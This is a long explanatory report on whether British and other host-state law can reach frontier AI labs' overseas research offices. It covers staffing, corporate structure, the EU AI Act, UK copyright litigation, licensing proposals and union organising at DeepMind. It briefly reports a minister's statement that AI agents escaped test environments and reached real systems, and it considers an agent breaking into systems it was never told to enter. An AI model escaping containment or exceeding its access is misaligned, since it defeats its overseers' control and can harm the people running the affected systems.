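# Host-state jurisdiction over frontier AI research sites outside the US and China

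## Which frontier AI teams work outside the US and China, and whose law covers them?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside China, the leading ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, which makes Gemini. All three belong to US parent companies but also employ people at offices abroad, especially in London. The host state is the country where an office is located, and the home state is the parent company's country, which here is almost always the United States.

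A researcher in a London office works under British law, including its rules on dismissal, secrecy and official inspection. The board that decides which models to build is usually in the US, as are most of the computers that train them. The model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are usually there too, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. What a host government can do with its jurisdiction depends partly on how many people work in the local office and what they do there. A sales office gives a government little influence over how a company builds its models. Research sites, where staff develop or test models, matter most, but company announcements tend not to distinguish them from sales and policy offices.

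### London

DeepMind has by far the largest team. City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* put DeepMind's UK staff at around 2,000 in early 2026. Many work at Platform 37, the headquarters Google opened beside King's Cross station in summer 2026.

Shepherd (2026), in *Google snaps up former UK HQ amid AI-driven spike in rents*, reports that Platform 37 houses around 4,500 people and that the older office at 6 Pancras Square brings the campus to 7,000. Google's UK managing director, Alessi (2026), announced the plan to buy 6 Pancras Square in *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*. Neither figure measures DeepMind's headcount, because the campus also houses people who work on Search and YouTube.

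DeepMind is also less fully a London company than it was a year ago. In August 2026, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) that Hassabis would hand over day-to-day management and become the lab's chair, advising from Platform 37. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab, including Gemini development and frontier research, and reports to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View, California, within the previous year, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026). This bears on whose law applies because the researchers remain in Britain, while the person who directs the Gemini programme does not live there.

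OpenAI's London office is about a tenth of the size. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reported around 200 staff in April 2026, across research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales. Only about 30 were researchers a few weeks earlier, when City AM reported that OpenAI would make London its largest research hub outside the US. OpenAI declined to say how many posts it would add, but its research chief, Mark Chen, promised that London staff would "own key components" of its frontier research. IT Pro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* reported that they had already worked on the coding tool Codex and on GPT-5.2.

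That promise came with a launch announcement that ministers were keen to celebrate, so the company's accounts are a useful check on it. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that the company had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and spent £117.8 million on research and development, up from £48.2 million the year before. At the average staff cost of £2.3 million, that research spending would pay for about 50 people. This estimate is rough because researchers probably cost more than the average and some of the money may not be pay. Still, it is consistent with a small but serious team of 30 researchers and some engineers.

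Anthropic had more than 200 people in London in April 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026), which does not include a separate figure for researchers. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the region, called the city one of the company's most important "research and commercial hubs" outside the US.

The new offices of OpenAI and Anthropic will together have room for 1,344 people. The two companies had about 400 people in London when they announced the space. The leases don't commit them to hiring, so 1,344 is best read as a maximum.

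### Zurich, Dublin, Singapore and the rest

There is much less evidence of model research outside London. OpenAI has announced two "applied AI labs" abroad. The first, in Singapore, has a reported budget of S$300 million and roughly 200 roles (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). The second, in Dublin, adds 200 jobs, bringing OpenAI's planned Irish hiring to 450 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). Applied work usually means fitting existing models to customers' needs. It can be technically demanding, but a government that closed such a lab would not interrupt the training of the next model.

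Anthropic's Singapore office looks even more commercial. The figures the company gave at the opening were about usage, such as the at least 1,500 government engineers who use its coding tool. The company also signed a memorandum with the Singapore government providing for technical exchanges on model evaluation, so the office may be involved in some safety work.

The evidence for a frontier team is stronger in Zurich. *Presse* (2026), a FinanzNachrichten summary of reporting by the Swiss newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger*, describes an Anthropic lease on 2,500 square metres with about 150 workplaces, but does not specify how many are for research. OpenAI's history in the city suggests that such teams may not last. It announced a Zurich office in December 2024, built around three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind, and by mid-2025 all three had left for Meta.

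| City | Company | Staff or capacity | Researchers | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London (figure is for the UK) | Google DeepMind | about 2,000 staff | no split given | early 2026, City AM |
| London | OpenAI | about 200 staff; 544 seats due in 2027 | about 30 | April 2026, RTÉ; researchers early 2026, City AM |
| London | Anthropic | more than 200 staff; space for 800 | no split given | April 2026, CDO Magazine |
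| Zurich | Anthropic | about 150 workplaces | not stated | November 2026, *Presse* |
| Dublin | OpenAI | 450 hires planned | applied lab, no split given | October 2026, Stan |
| Singapore | OpenAI | roughly 200 roles | applied lab, no split given | May 2026, Constantin |
| Singapore | Anthropic | no figure | no figure | October 2026, Constantin |

Toronto, Paris, Tokyo and Tel Aviv are also known for AI, but the evidence of US-owned frontier work there is weaker than their reputations suggest. Toronto's reputation comes largely from its university, where Geoffrey Hinton's group helped start the current era of deep learning in 2012, and from Cohere, a Canadian company whose home state is Canada. Paris has Mistral, whose home state is France. Google opened an AI centre in Paris in 2024 for about 300 researchers and engineers, but it mixed research groups with product teams such as YouTube and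 Chrome. OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo, also in 2024, and put a former head of Amazon's cloud business in Japan in charge, which suggests a sales office. The strongest evidence for Tel Aviv is that Safe Superintelligence, a US start-up, named the city as one of its two locations when it launched in 2024. These facts don't provide a current headcount of people building frontier models, and Google has researchers in several of these cities. On this evidence, London is the only city on the list where a host government can point to a frontier research workforce in the thousands.

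### Making rules, deciding cases, enforcing them

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules, decide cases under them and enforce the decisions. A state often has some of these powers over an AI lab but not all three.

A state can make rules on several grounds. The simplest is territory. Parliament can regulate what anyone does in London. Nationality lets a state bind its own citizens, and companies registered under its law, wherever they act. The Bribery Act 2010, for example, makes a British citizen liable for a bribe paid in another country. The third ground, effects, is more contested. A state relying on it regulates conduct abroad because of the harm it does at home, as US courts have done with foreign price-fixing cartels since the 1940s. British data protection law rests on a related idea when it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK.

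Courts need their own basis for hearing a case, and the grounds are similar to those already described. An English court can hear a claim against a company that is registered or has a place of business in England. In defined situations, it can also allow a claimant to serve papers on a defendant abroad, for instance where the claimant suffered the damage in England. If the defendant ignores the proceedings and has no assets in England, the claimant must rely on a foreign court to enforce any judgment.

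A state can enforce its laws almost only within its own territory. British police cannot search an office in California, and British bailiffs cannot disconnect a data centre in Texas, even if a British statute clearly forbids what goes on inside. A state that bases its jurisdiction on a person's nationality, or on the effects of conduct within its territory, must still wait until the person or the money comes within its borders, or ask the other government for help.

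The classic illustration is the 1926 collision on the high seas between a French steamer, the *Lotus*, and a Turkish ship, which killed eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France protested, and the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey in 1927. The judges held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer because the collision had its effects on a Turkish ship, but it could arrest him only because he had come ashore. Later treaties and state practice have narrowed the freedom to apply laws abroad, but the rule against exercising power on another state's territory without permission still stands.

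If Parliament prohibited a certain kind of training run anywhere in the world because the resulting model would endanger people in Britain, British judges would apply the statute. But a company running the training in the US, with no people or property in Britain, could continue. A host state's power over a frontier lab therefore depends mostly on the people and property the lab keeps in that country.

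### One researcher in King's Cross

Take a researcher who works on Gemini at Platform 37. British authorities can reach quite a lot:

- The researcher, whatever passport they hold. A court can summon them as a witness, and the police can arrest them if they commit an offence.
- The employment contract, because the work takes place in London. A British tribunal can hear a dispute about it.
- The laptop and any papers, which police can seize with a warrant. A laptop in a lab of this kind is mostly a terminal, though. The large files and the computing jobs it controls are somewhere else.
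- The premises, which officials can enter where a statute gives them the power.
- The local company, with its records, bank accounts and other property.
- That company's directors, who owe legal duties under the Companies Act 2006 and can face personal penalties under many other statutes.

The British company that bears DeepMind's name is DeepMind Technologies Limited. According to its 2024 filing, DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, its workforce is directly employed by other companies in the group owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. An order telling DeepMind Technologies to discipline or retain its own employees would not work, because their contracts are with other companies. An authority would first have to find out which Alphabet company signed them. The two directors in the filing, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, do not lead the research.

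OpenAI's arrangement is simpler because its British subsidiary has its own employees, but the subsidiary is still closely tied to its parent. By Ingham's figures, £168 million of the £258 million it spent on London staff in 2025 was share-based compensation. About two thirds of the spending was therefore on compensation whose value depends on how the OpenAI group performs.

The parent company's board falls under American jurisdiction. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its planned share sale, describes an unusually elaborate example. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco. A trust with no financial stake in the company generally elects the majority of the directors, and after the sale a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Employees receive a class of share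 that votes only on limited questions. A British regulator would have no formal way to change that board's decisions from London.

The DeepMind filing offers indirect evidence about training clusters, the thousands of linked processors on which a lab trains a model. Companies of DeepMind Technologies' size must report their energy use, and it reported 7.4 million kilowatt-hours for 2024, an average of about 845 kilowatts. The largest AI training sites draw hundreds of megawatts. So the British company runs offices, and the notes to its emissions figures mention office heating and cooling. The energy figure covers only operations the company controls, so it cannot be used to locate machines that other parts of Google operate. It does show that the company's own operations include no frontier training cluster that an order addressed to DeepMind Technologies could cover.

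Other labs' plans to put large computers in Britain have gone badly so far. RTÉ reported that OpenAI paused its main British data centre project in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation. Three months later, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the scheme, and that an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer was supposed to go.

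These locations could change. Google has put £790 million into a data centre at Waltham Cross, just north of London, which Shepherd describes as its first wholly owned data centre in the UK. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* that Anthropic's data centre ambitions now extend to Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

More local computing would also affect where the weights are kept. Weights are files, and a lab can keep copies in several places at once. A data centre that serves a model to customers needs a working copy of the model's weights, even if the model was trained on another continent. If Google serves Gemini from Waltham Cross, a copy of Gemini's weights, presumably encrypted, is in Hertfordshire. Labs have good security reasons not to publish such details, so outsiders can reasonably assume that the weights are in the US but can't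 verify it.

### What a British subsidiary can do when told

Lab offices abroad usually belong to a subsidiary, a company that the parent owns. English law has treated a company as a legal person distinct from its shareholders since *Salomon v Salomon* in 1897. So the subsidiary has its own duties and debts, and an order against it is not an order against its parent.

DeepMind Technologies is controlled by another English company, DeepMind Holdings, which has at least 75% of the votes and can appoint or remove the directors, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. Google LLC, an American company higher in the group, has promised in writing to support DeepMind Technologies financially for at least a year at a time. All of DeepMind Technologies' £1,325 million turnover in 2024 was payment for research from other companies in the group, which is also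 relevant to who owns the results. DeepMind's directors say that management reports on research collaborations and compliance to the Alphabet board, which then shares the information with them.

Suppose a British court ordered DeepMind Technologies to stop a Gemini training run in the US. The company's directors could ask Google LLC to stop the run but could not instruct it to, because Google LLC is above them in the corporate structure. They could also tell the company's London staff to stop contributing, to the extent that they manage them. If nobody under their authority had the credentials to halt the run, they could do nothing more. English courts do not ordinarily order a party to do something outside its power, or punish it for failing to.

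A 2021 UK Supreme Court decision limited the power to demand documents held abroad. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery in England, was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, a US engineering group. It wanted papers that the American parent held abroad, so it handed a formal demand to one of the parent's officers during a meeting in London. The court rejected the demand because the parent had no business of its own in Britain and the statute did not extend to a foreign company's documents held abroad. The judges added that a company registered in the UK would have had to produce its own documents, even those stored overseas.

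So where a file is stored does not decide whether a British subsidiary must hand it over. The subsidiary has to hand over its own files even if they are on a server in Oregon, but it may have no power to hand over its parent's files from the same server. Parliament can pass a statute that expressly covers foreign parents, but enforcement would again be a problem.

What a subsidiary can do is a question of fact that depends on how the lab arranges its work. If engineers in London hold administrator rights over a training run, an order to their employer can immediately affect a machine in another country. If Chen's promise holds and London staff run key components of OpenAI's research, the company's British arm will be able to do more, and a British court will be able to require more of it. The parent can reduce that ability within hours by withdrawing the London office's access.

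Whatever powers the subsidiary has, a state can also put so much pressure on it that the parent gives way. This is leverage, the ability to change what a lab does because refusing would be worse for it than complying. A fine on DeepMind Technologies would fall on a company with total assets of £687 million at the end of 2024, a small sum for Alphabet. Losing the use of 2,000 people at King's Cross would hurt Alphabet much more.

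## Does AI regulation apply to the place where research is done?

AI laws usually apply when a company offers a model or a product to people in a country, wherever the company built it. A lab that sells a model in France has the same duties under EU law whether its researchers work in Paris or in California. Opening or closing a Paris office would do little to change those duties.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI is an exception. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the largest of them must report on the risks of models they use only internally. But most of these companies have their headquarters in California, so the law is not an example of a host state regulating a lab whose parent company is based elsewhere.

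### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is an example of a market-based law. Article 2 sets out whom it covers, starting with "providers", the companies that develop an AI system or model and release it under their own name. The text in INNOQ's *Article 2 Scope* covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and examples include GPT, Claude and Gemini.

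In the European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), "placing on the market" means making something available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system to a user for its first use, or using it oneself in the EU for its intended purpose.

Article 2 excludes most research. Paragraph 6 excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university's protein-folding model would probably qualify, but Gemini would not, because Google sells it. Paragraph 8 is much more useful to a frontier lab. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, it excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the model reaches the market, even if the purpose is commercial. The Act still covers testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law, such as data protection, continues to apply.

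The reason, according to Recital 25 in the Act's explanatory preamble, is that legislators did not want to interfere with research and development before release. The online edition AI Act Explorer shows that the company must comply once it releases the model, and that the Act still covers any other AI product researchers use in their work. For example, a Dublin lab that bought software to rank job applicants would have to follow the rules on hiring software, even if it was hiring scientists.

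A company's Paris office could spend a year training and testing a model, and the EU AI Act would require almost nothing of the office until the company prepared to release the model in Europe.

There is one argument for giving the office a larger role. Suppose engineers in Dublin use an unreleased model to write the company's own software. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use in the EU, so the lab has arguably put an AI system into service there and ended the research exclusion. However, another recital exempts models from the duties when a company uses them for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act's heaviest duties on AI systems also depend on the use, and writing software is not on its list of high-risk uses. Even if the argument succeeds, it would matter only for offices in the EU, such as those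 in Dublin or Paris, and not for those in London or Zurich.

The duties on general-purpose models do require companies to account for work they did before release. Under Article 53, a provider must document how it trained the model, and the Act's annexes specify what the documents must contain (EU-OSHA, 2024). The provider must also publish a summary of the training material and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If training a model takes more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, which can happen before training ends.

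The EU can therefore learn a good deal about a training run in Texas because the company wants European customers. It would get the same information even if the company had no European researchers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify its implementation.

### What a London lab may do without permission

Britain has no equivalent law and relies on existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* quotes the minister Baroness Lloyd describing this approach as regulating AI "at the point of use". The medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, and the Financial Conduct Authority can examine a bank's lending software. A researcher training a model in King's Cross has no patients or borrowers, so neither regulator has an obvious reason to inspect the site.

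Soon after its election, the Labour government promised to change this. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, it pledged requirements for "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", BusinessCloud reported. No government bill followed. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills but no plans to regulate AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). One of those bills would temporarily loosen existing rules so that companies could test new products.

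Events over the summer put ministers under pressure. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that AI agents had escaped test environments and reached real computer systems. Narayan promised £115 million for AI biosecurity and incident response, and new security guidance, but no frontier AI bill.

The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence in the UK, meaning AI able to overpower or evade the state. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government refused, but it was still "exploring" narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The Commons listed the bill's second reading,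 its first full debate, for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft published by the campaign group ControlAI, would affect current research as well as future machines. It would require the Home Secretary to list automated AI research, which frontier labs already pursue openly, among the prohibited activities. A researcher in London could commit an offence by helping a model design and run AI experiments without human approval at each main stage.

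Ministers' position varied during the autumn. In late September, Narayan saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". By 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, promised only to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report AI incidents and near misses. That bill mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so ministers would have to extend it to regulate model development.

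Sobel has also tried to use the cyber bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposed power to shut down data centres in the UK during an AI emergency. Because this power would depend entirely on location, it would not cover the American data centres where London teams do most of their training.

Two parliamentary committees have criticised the lack of rules for developers. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that the law does not target companies that create AI systems. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) confirmed that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee listed ten gaps, including weak controls on training and internal use, and no power to halt deployment.

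On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing of frontier models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, quotes the main reason, which was that a law that deprived Britain of access to the best models "would be counterproductive". Reynolds added that no single country could solve the problem with its own laws.

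This is a reasonable worry about rules on release, because a company could respond to a British testing requirement by not offering the model to British customers. It is a weaker objection to rules on what staff do in London, because a company could obey those rules, or move the staff, and still sell the same model in Britain. The business committee similarly overlooks where staff work when it describes most frontier developers as beyond Britain's jurisdiction because their headquarters are in the US or China. That description fits Alphabet's board, but DeepMind's staff in King's Cross are within Britain's jurisdiction.

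As of early December 2026, a lab in London needs no AI licence to train a model of any size. It does not have to tell the government before training starts, or before it gives an unreleased model control of the lab's own computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, depends on the labs' cooperation. General laws still apply, including data protection and the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which prohibits hacking. But prosecutors would have to show that a person intended the unauthorised access, which would be difficult if an agent broke into a system nobody had told it to enter.

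### Copyright and *Getty Images v Stability AI*

*UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan, the minister, thought a frontier AI bill unnecessary, claiming that copyright already makes it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" in Britain. Narayan also said that the country lacked the data centres and energy to build superintelligence. Both obstacles concern machines in Britain and would not stop a researcher in London from using machines in America.

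The claim about copyright is partly right. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it in the United Kingdom. Training normally involves copying works onto the computers that process them. British law permits copying for computational analysis without the owner's permission only when the research is non-commercial. A company that copied a million unlicensed books onto a server in London to train a commercial model would therefore probably infringe British copyright. Copying them onto a server in Oregon would not infringe British copyright, but American copyright law would apply.

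"Illegal" is still too strong. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A company can train on material it owns or has licensed. Infringement usually leads to a lawsuit by the copyright owner, not a prosecution, and no official has the job of stopping the training run.

A 2023 lawsuit showed that the location of training matters. Getty Images, an American photo agency, sued Stability AI, a London company, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Stability asked the High Court to dismiss the training claim before trial, arguing that the training had taken place on servers in the US. In December 2023 the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that the evidence on its face supported Stability. But she found that it left enough questions unanswered that Getty should have a chance to see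 the company's internal documents, and she allowed the claim to proceed.

Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty withdrew its training claim against Stability during the 2025 trial, admitting that it had no evidence of training in the UK. According to Mondaq, the court's later order recorded that the judge had not decided the issue. London labs therefore have no ruling on whether training infringes copyright, or on how much of the work must happen in the UK for UK copyright to apply. The case also shows how hard such a claim is to prove, even against a company with its headquarters in London.

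That left Getty's claim about the finished model. Popple and Acton (2026) explain that sections 22 and 23 of the 1988 Act prohibit a company from importing or distributing an "infringing copy" if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the copy is infringing. An article made abroad can qualify if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because training it in Britain would have required unlawful copying, and that bringing it into Britain was therefore unlawful.

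The judge rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. According to HLC, she accepted that downloading a model could count as importing it. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it had never contained Getty's photographs. Getty won only minor findings on trade marks.

In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The High Court transcript, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, describes the point as novel and one on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Breese's October 2026 account still gives the High Court's ruling as the outcome.

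A win for Getty on appeal would make the location of training much less important. A model trained in the US could become an infringing copy when a company brought it to Britain, so a copy of the weights in Google's data centre at Waltham Cross might be unlawful even if the training copies never left America. British copyright would then work more like the AI Act, whose copyright duty is intended to cover any model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained.

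### A training run started from London

Suppose a researcher at Platform 37 starts a training run on Google's servers in the US. This involves several acts, which British law treats differently.

First, someone collects the data. If software on American servers downloads a set of books and stores them there, those copies are in the US. If a researcher then downloads a few hundred of the books to a laptop in London to check their quality, those copies are in Britain, and British copyright law applies to them.

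Next, the researcher decides to start the run and types the command in London, but the machines copy the books in the US. Authorising someone else to copy a work is also an infringement, but only if the copying takes place in the UK. A claimant could argue that the researcher is personally doing the copying, partly from London. No judge has ruled on that argument because Getty withdrew its claim.

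The claimant might do better to bring a claim under American copyright law in an English court. In 2011, in a case about *Star Wars* stormtrooper helmets, the UK Supreme Court held that English courts can hear a claim against a British defendant for infringing foreign copyright. An English judge could therefore decide whether a British company had infringed American copyright, including whether the American defence of "fair use" applied. The London office would help the claimant find a court, but it would not make British copyright law apply.

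While the training run continues, the researcher watches charts and adjusts settings. This may be the most valuable work anyone in London does on the model, and copyright law barely applies to it. Later downloading the weights to London could count as importing the model, but on the High Court's reasoning the model is not an infringing copy unless it stores the works it was trained on.

Data protection law treats the same run differently. The UK GDPR, Britain's main law on personal data, covers processing connected with the activities of a company's British establishment, even if the computers are abroad. If the training data include personal information and the London office is involved in processing it, the law can apply to processing on the American servers. The Computer Misuse Act also covers a person in Britain who hacks a computer overseas. Parliament can write laws that cover someone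 in London controlling a machine elsewhere, but it hasn't written one about training AI models.

### What a licence for AI research would cover

Britain does require permission for some kinds of research, and ties that permission to a place. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. A research licence covers one project at one set of premises for up to three years, and names the person responsible for the work. Inspectors can enter the laboratory and check the records. In 2016 the regulator allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute, a few minutes' walk from Platform 37, to edit genes in embryos.

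Animal research needs separate permission for the establishment, the project and each person who carries out procedures. A lab still needs the project licence even if its building is well run.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a British regulator for the most advanced AI development. If Parliament gave such a regulator a licensing system modelled on embryo research, it would have to settle several things in order:

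1. **The activity.** A licence for training on computers in the UK would cover very little of what frontier labs do. To include the work in London, the law would have to cover taking part from Britain in training or testing a model, wherever the computers are. A threshold such as the EU's 10^25 operations would exclude most universities and small companies.
2. **The licence holder.** Because DeepMind Technologies does not employ DeepMind's staff, the law would need to identify whichever Alphabet company controls the work, and probably a senior person in London as well.
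3. **The project.** The application would describe the planned run, the data, the abilities the lab expects the model to have and who can stop it. Labs change their plans during training, so the regulator would also have to decide which changes need a fresh application.
4. **The conditions.** These might include keeping test agents off the internet, reporting incidents and giving inspectors access to the training records.
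5. **The penalty.** If the regulator suspended the licence, people in Britain would have to stop working on the model.

Testing would be easier to license than training. A team in London that tests an unreleased agent can see what it does and change its permissions, and inspectors could watch the test from the same room. Inspectors could learn much less about a training run by visiting an office where researchers work on laptops.

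As a point of law, a carefully drafted statute can cover AI research done in the host state even when the computation runs on foreign servers. ControlAI's draft treats an activity as taking place in the UK if a "substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps happens there, which excludes activities carried out wholly abroad. A run on servers in Texas could qualify if engineers in London designed and managed it. The draft does not define "substantial", so a company could try to keep London's share of the work just low enough to avoid the law.

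The practical side of the objection is harder to answer. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors demand access to an AI system, let ministers order a company to suspend its work, and allow fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. But the American parent would still control the model and could continue the run without its London staff. Suspending a licence at Platform 37 would only stop the people there from working on the model, whereas suspending one at the Crick stops the experiment because the embryos are in the building.

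## What power does British employment law give over a frontier lab?

British employment law already applies to everyone who works at Platform 37 and gives them rights that a parent company in California cannot remove. The power to use these rights lies mostly with the workers and their unions. Ministers have only a small part in enforcing them, and Britain has no AI research licence to suspend.

### Rights a contract cannot remove

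The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects employees who work in Britain from unfair dismissal, whatever law governs their contract, so a DeepMind employee in Britain would keep this protection even if their contract stated that Californian law applied. A clause giving up the right is generally void. In most of the US, by contrast, an employer can dismiss people without giving a reason.

An employee currently needs two years' service to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. From January 2027, the Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to cut this to six months and remove the cap on compensation. The cap matters a great deal for highly paid employees such as OpenAI's London staff.

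Discrimination claims require no minimum period of service, and the law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones. In *Anti-Zionist academic successful in claim for philosophical belief discrimination*, Sammour describes a tribunal's ruling for David Miller, a professor whom the University of Bristol dismissed after comments about Zionism. Other tribunals do not have to follow that ruling, and employers may act on how someone expresses a belief if the response is proportionate.

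A former DeepMind engineer is now testing these rights in a claim against Google for unfair dismissal, belief discrimination and retaliation for whistleblowing. According to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), the engineer used internal forums, emails and flyers to object to Google's work for the Israeli military, and helped organise a petition against the company's change of policy on weapons. Google dismissed the engineer in autumn 2025. In Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*, a DeepMind spokesperson said that this account "does not accurately reflect the facts", and that Google would not dismiss someone for sharing opinions in line with its policies.

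Even if the engineer wins, the tribunal cannot rule on whether Google should sell to the Israeli military. It can order Google to take the engineer back, but an employer that refuses usually just pays more compensation, which is a small cost for Alphabet.

The state enforces some employment rights itself. The Fair Work Agency, which opened in April 2026, covers matters such as the minimum wage and holiday pay, which are unlikely to be a problem for a Gemini researcher. The 2025 Act also includes a power for ministers to bring a tribunal claim in place of a worker who is not going to bring one. But the claim would have to concern a wrong done to that worker, so ministers could not use the power to challenge a training run.

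### The union campaign at DeepMind

Unite, a large general union, and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology staff, first tried to organise Google's whole British workforce. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists the complaints behind that effort, including the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations and pay. Staff could sign a petition supporting bargaining over pay, hours and holidays.

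The unions took the case to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the independent tribunal that decides disputes over union recognition. Its file on their application concerning Google UK Limited, *CAC Outcome* (2025), is dated 21 November 2025. Six months later, a DeepMind spokesperson confirmed that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

The campaign at DeepMind started over a different grievance. In February 2025, Alphabet dropped a public commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal.

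CWU members at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, and on 5 May the two unions wrote to management. The vote is weak evidence of opinion across the office, because only CWU members took part and the union did not announce how many there were. The company made the same point in its reply, telling Nolan that "there has been no vote to unionize".

The workers had several demands:

- Google should stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries, and restore the commitment it dropped in 2025.
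- An independent body should oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.
- Individual researchers should be able to refuse a project on moral grounds.
- Staff should learn more about how customers will use their models, and should get some assurance about layoffs caused by automation, according to WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*.

Google answered on 19 May, the last of the ten working days it had to respond. It declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet them through Acas, the state-funded conciliation service. A spokesperson quoted in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026) described the rejected request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", a list that includes none of the demands that started the campaign. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*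 (2026) welcomed the offer and predicted a ballot within months.

The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the talks to its personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the unions applied to the CAC on 12 November. DeepMind's spokesperson, Tom Hewett, replied that the company had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. On the military contracts, Google has defended its work for governments while maintaining that AI should not run autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

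The most recent account, from 1 December, is Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). She expected a vote "soon" but gave no date. She wrote that the unions would represent 1,200 staff, while WIRED's figure was about 1,000.

### How a union can force recognition

A British worker can join a union without the employer's permission. Recognition means that the employer agrees to negotiate with the union on behalf of a group of workers, including those who have not joined. Statutory recognition is the procedure that can oblige an unwilling employer to do this. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition* describes the procedure's six main steps for applications from 30 October 2026. The DeepMind unions applied 13 days after that date.

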